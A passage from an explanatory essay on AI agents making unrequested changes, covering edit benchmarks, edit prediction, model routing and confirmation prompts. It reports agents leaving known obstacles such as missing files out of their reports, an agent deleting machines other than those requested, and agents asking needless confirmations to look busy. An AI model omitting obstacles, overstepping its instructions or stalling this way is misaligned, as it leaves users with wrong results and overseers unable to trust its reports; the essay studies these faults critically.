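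Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving four models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by about six points on average. But Laban and colleagues used only a basic set of tools, and commercial agents may use better ones.

Pictures fared much worse than text. In a small trial with nine image models, the best score was 63 after two edits and about 30 after 20 edits. Someone who wants an assistant to make several changes to a photograph would do better to request them all at once, or to go back to the original each time, than to keep editing the latest version.

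The test is harsher than most real use, since few people ask for 20 reorganisations of a document without checking it. It also used models from early 2026 and before, and progress has been fast, with only 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But results differed greatly between fields, which the average doesn't show. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code almost perfectly, whereas the best model reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. So a programmer who has had good results with an agent can't assume it will handle a recipe collection or the household accounts as well.

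### What the closing report leaves out

In November 2026, OpenAI found a different fault in its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A missing file is one such obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

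Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a year of receipts, and the file for March is missing. An agent that adds up the other eleven months and tells the user March is missing has done something useful. If it gives the same total without mentioning March, the user has a wrong figure and no reason to doubt it.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions are easy to add, but they protect only Codex users. Another company could build the same model into its own app without them.

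### Can an agent guess what the user will ask for?

Acting early would be less risky if agents could predict what their users want. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested this on real conversations in which users asked ChatGPT to change something it had produced, such as code or an email. Models read the conversation before each request and guessed what the user would ask for. Another model counted a guess as correct only if it covered everything the user had asked for.

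GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of eight models, guessed the user's request correctly 28% of the time with one guess and 47% with five. Guessing the same five popular requests in every conversation was right 17% of the time.

Some requests were very hard to predict. After ChatGPT had polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. Nothing earlier in the conversation mentioned that meeting. When a request contained new information like this, five guesses from GPT-6.1 Sol included the correct request only 18% of the time, compared with 57% for other requests.

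These results support offering suggestions much more than acting. In 72% of cases, an agent that acted on its best guess would have done something other than what the user asked for, though some of those edits might have been partly right. It would do worse in ordinary use, because every conversation in the test led to a request for a change, while many real users want nothing changed.

Suppose a correct early edit gives the user a benefit *b*, and a wrong one does harm *c*. With a success rate of 28%, acting early helps on average only if 0.28*b* is greater than 0.72*c*, so *c* must be less than about 0.39*b*. If typing the request would take 20 seconds, the user must be able to spot and undo a wrong edit in under eight seconds. A user might manage that with a changed heading, but not with a rewritten page.

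Even suggestions can become a nuisance, so Kikuta trained a small model to predict when the guesses were likely to be right and hide them otherwise. At one setting, users of GPT-6.1 Sol would have seen suggestions 72% less often, and the share of the lists shown that contained the right request would have risen from 47% to 62%. The filter would also have hidden 63% of the correct guesses. That seems a good trade for an agent that acts, since when it misses a chance to help, the user only has to type for a few seconds.

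### Changes to the request itself

Chat products can also change a user's request, or which model handles it, before any work begins. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was several models under one name. OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, an earlier reasoning model, along with smaller versions of both. A router in ChatGPT chose between the faster gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking based on the question.

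OpenAI announced the router at the launch, and in early September it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

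Routing spares people from choosing a model for every question, which most don't want to do, and it may give somebody in distress a safer answer from a slower model. But the router also overrode the choice of people who had deliberately picked GPT-4o, and didn't notify them at the time.

With iOS 26, requests that Siri and Apple's Writing Tools pass to ChatGPT switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to 9to5Mac. Models differ in how much of a writer's style they keep, so the same request could produce noticeably different text after the update.

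Image generators may rewrite a user's request. In DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, a language model first expanded each prompt into a longer, more detailed one. OpenAI told developers in its documentation that they could not turn this off, and it returned the new prompt with the picture. The added detail probably produces a better picture for someone who types "a dog in a park", but it works against the request of someone who wants a plain diagram. A user who never sees the longer prompt may waste time rewording the short one.

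### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of another question. Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models to stay within what people have asked and authorised them to do, and to be honest about what they did and did not do. It also advises special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

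By these standards, deleting machine 6 was a clear failure, and so is a report that leaves out the missing March receipts. The documents describe what the companies aim for in training, so users can't treat them as guarantees, but they do give users and outside testers something definite to hold the companies to.

OpenAI describes a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra. The model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but "waits for your input on consequential decisions".

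This removes much of the inconvenience of asking, since the user doesn't have to sit and wait. But it relies on the model to recognise which decisions are consequential, and GPT-5.6 Sol evidently didn't treat choosing a different machine as consequential. It would be safer for the surrounding software to require confirmation for a few kinds of action, such as sending, paying, publishing and permanently deleting, regardless of the model's assessment.

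### When is a question worth the interruption?

A simple rule is that the agent should ask when the expected harm of a mistake, *wL*, is greater than the burden of asking, *q*. Here *w* is the chance that a step is wrong, and *L* is the harm if it is.

Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time and answering a question takes the user five seconds. If the agent is filing a document and a mistake would take the user a minute to fix, acting without asking loses the user 1.2 seconds on average, so the agent should act. If it is sending a message and the user would need an hour to put things right after it went to the wrong person, the average loss is 72 seconds, so the agent should ask.

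But the missing file is a minor problem only if the user notices the mistake. Suppose the user misses half of these mistakes and later loses an hour looking for each missing file. The expected loss is then 0.02 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 3,600), or about 37 seconds, which makes asking worthwhile. Including the file's new location in the report would take even less of the user's time. An action therefore counts as reversible only if the agent tells the user about it, so the omissions in GPT-6.2's reports are more serious than they look.

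The usual objection to asking people for confirmation is that they soon click through without reading. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid pestering them. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 for deceptive behaviour included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a fault it had already found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Such requests can be deceptive because an agent that keeps asking whether to start can look busy while doing nothing.

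The objection is sound, but it applies only to frequent prompts. An agent might take 200 steps a day, four of them risky. If it asks about every step and the user reads one prompt in twenty, the user will read a prompt about a risky step roughly once every five days. If it asks only about the risky steps and the user reads 80% of the prompts, the user will read about three a day. These reading rates are invented, but asking only about risky steps would still protect the user better under quite different ones.

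The content of a confirmation prompt matters too. The user in OpenAI's example had just asked for three machines to be deleted, so they would have quickly agreed to "Delete three machines?" They would probably have refused if asked, "I can't find machines 1, 2 and 3. Delete 5, 6 and 7 instead?"

### Will silent features make people careless or suspicious?

People will bring habits from their phones to these agents, and there are two opposite predictions about the effect. One is that, after years of silent processing, people will accept steps they can't see. A person whose phone has always corrected their spelling, sharpened their pictures and shortened their messages may not find it strange when an agent answers an email for them. Most of those silent changes were harmless, so not checking them has usually caused no problems.

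The other prediction is that people who discover silent changes become suspicious and delegate less. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, exposure damaged trust more than disclosure did, and finding an unreported deletion may likewise damage trust more than being told about it. Suspicion can also be misplaced, as it was with the suggested replies in Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment. A suspicious user might refuse to let an agent sort photographs, which is easy to reverse, but still let it edit the household accounts.

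None of these experiments tests either prediction, because none followed people as they moved from silent features to agents. A direct test would randomly give new phone owners either silent processing or the same processing with notices. After some months, everyone would get an agent that made a few planted mistakes, and researchers would record how many tasks each person delegated and how many mistakes they caught. If silence makes people careless, the owners without notices should delegate more tasks and catch fewer of the agent's mistakes. If silence makes people distrustful, the owners without notices who discovered the processing should delegate less than the owners who had notices.

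The researchers would need to report results separately for owners who discovered the processing and those who didn't, because both predictions could be right. Most owners might never notice it and trust the agent too much, while a minority might find out and trust the agent too little. Average trust might then match that of the group with notices, even though few people in the silent group had a sound basis for deciding what to delegate.
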